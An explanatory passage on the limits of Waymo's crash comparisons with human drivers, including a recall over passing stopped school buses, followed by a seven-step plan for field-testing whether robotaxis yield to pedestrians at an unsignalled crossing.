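Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts only crashes in which something touched its car. It excludes a pedestrian who falls while dodging a robotaxi, and police records usually wouldn't include a similar fall involving a human driver. Leaving out these falls keeps the comparison fair, but it also omits the encounters that matter most for judging courtesy. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses, a failure to yield that can happen many times before anyone is hurt.

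### A test plan for one crossing

This plan suits a crossing without traffic lights on a 40 km/h street, where a robotaxi passes about every five minutes.

1. Count only cars that are at least 40 metres away when the tester reaches the kerb. A gentle stop takes 31 metres, and half a second of reaction time adds nearly six.
2. Have the tester stand in the same place and start in the same way every time, as JAF's staff do, and step out only after the car has stopped. Where the duty to yield begins in the crosswalk, test it only if a parking lane keeps the tester out of the car's path.
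3. Make 30 visits of about two hours, on different days and including some after dark and in rain. On each visit, run 20 trials in which the tester faces the road and five, in random order, in which the tester looks at a phone and doesn't want to cross. Stops in those five are needless ones.
4. Repeat the 20 waiting trials with human drivers on each visit. With 600 encounters for each group, the yielding rates should be accurate to within five or six points, even allowing for similarities within a visit.
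5. Film ordinary pedestrians from the roadside to measure their waiting times, aborted crossings and separation from the car, along with its speed and braking. Ask some of them on the far side how safe they felt, including older people and people with poor sight.
6. Set the pass marks before the first visit. If the lower end of the interval has to be above 90%, 570 stops in 600 would pass, with a range of about 92% to 97%. If none of 300 filmed pedestrians has to step back, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100.
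7. Repeat the test after each major software update, and again after six and twelve months even if the software hasn't changed, because pedestrians may have.
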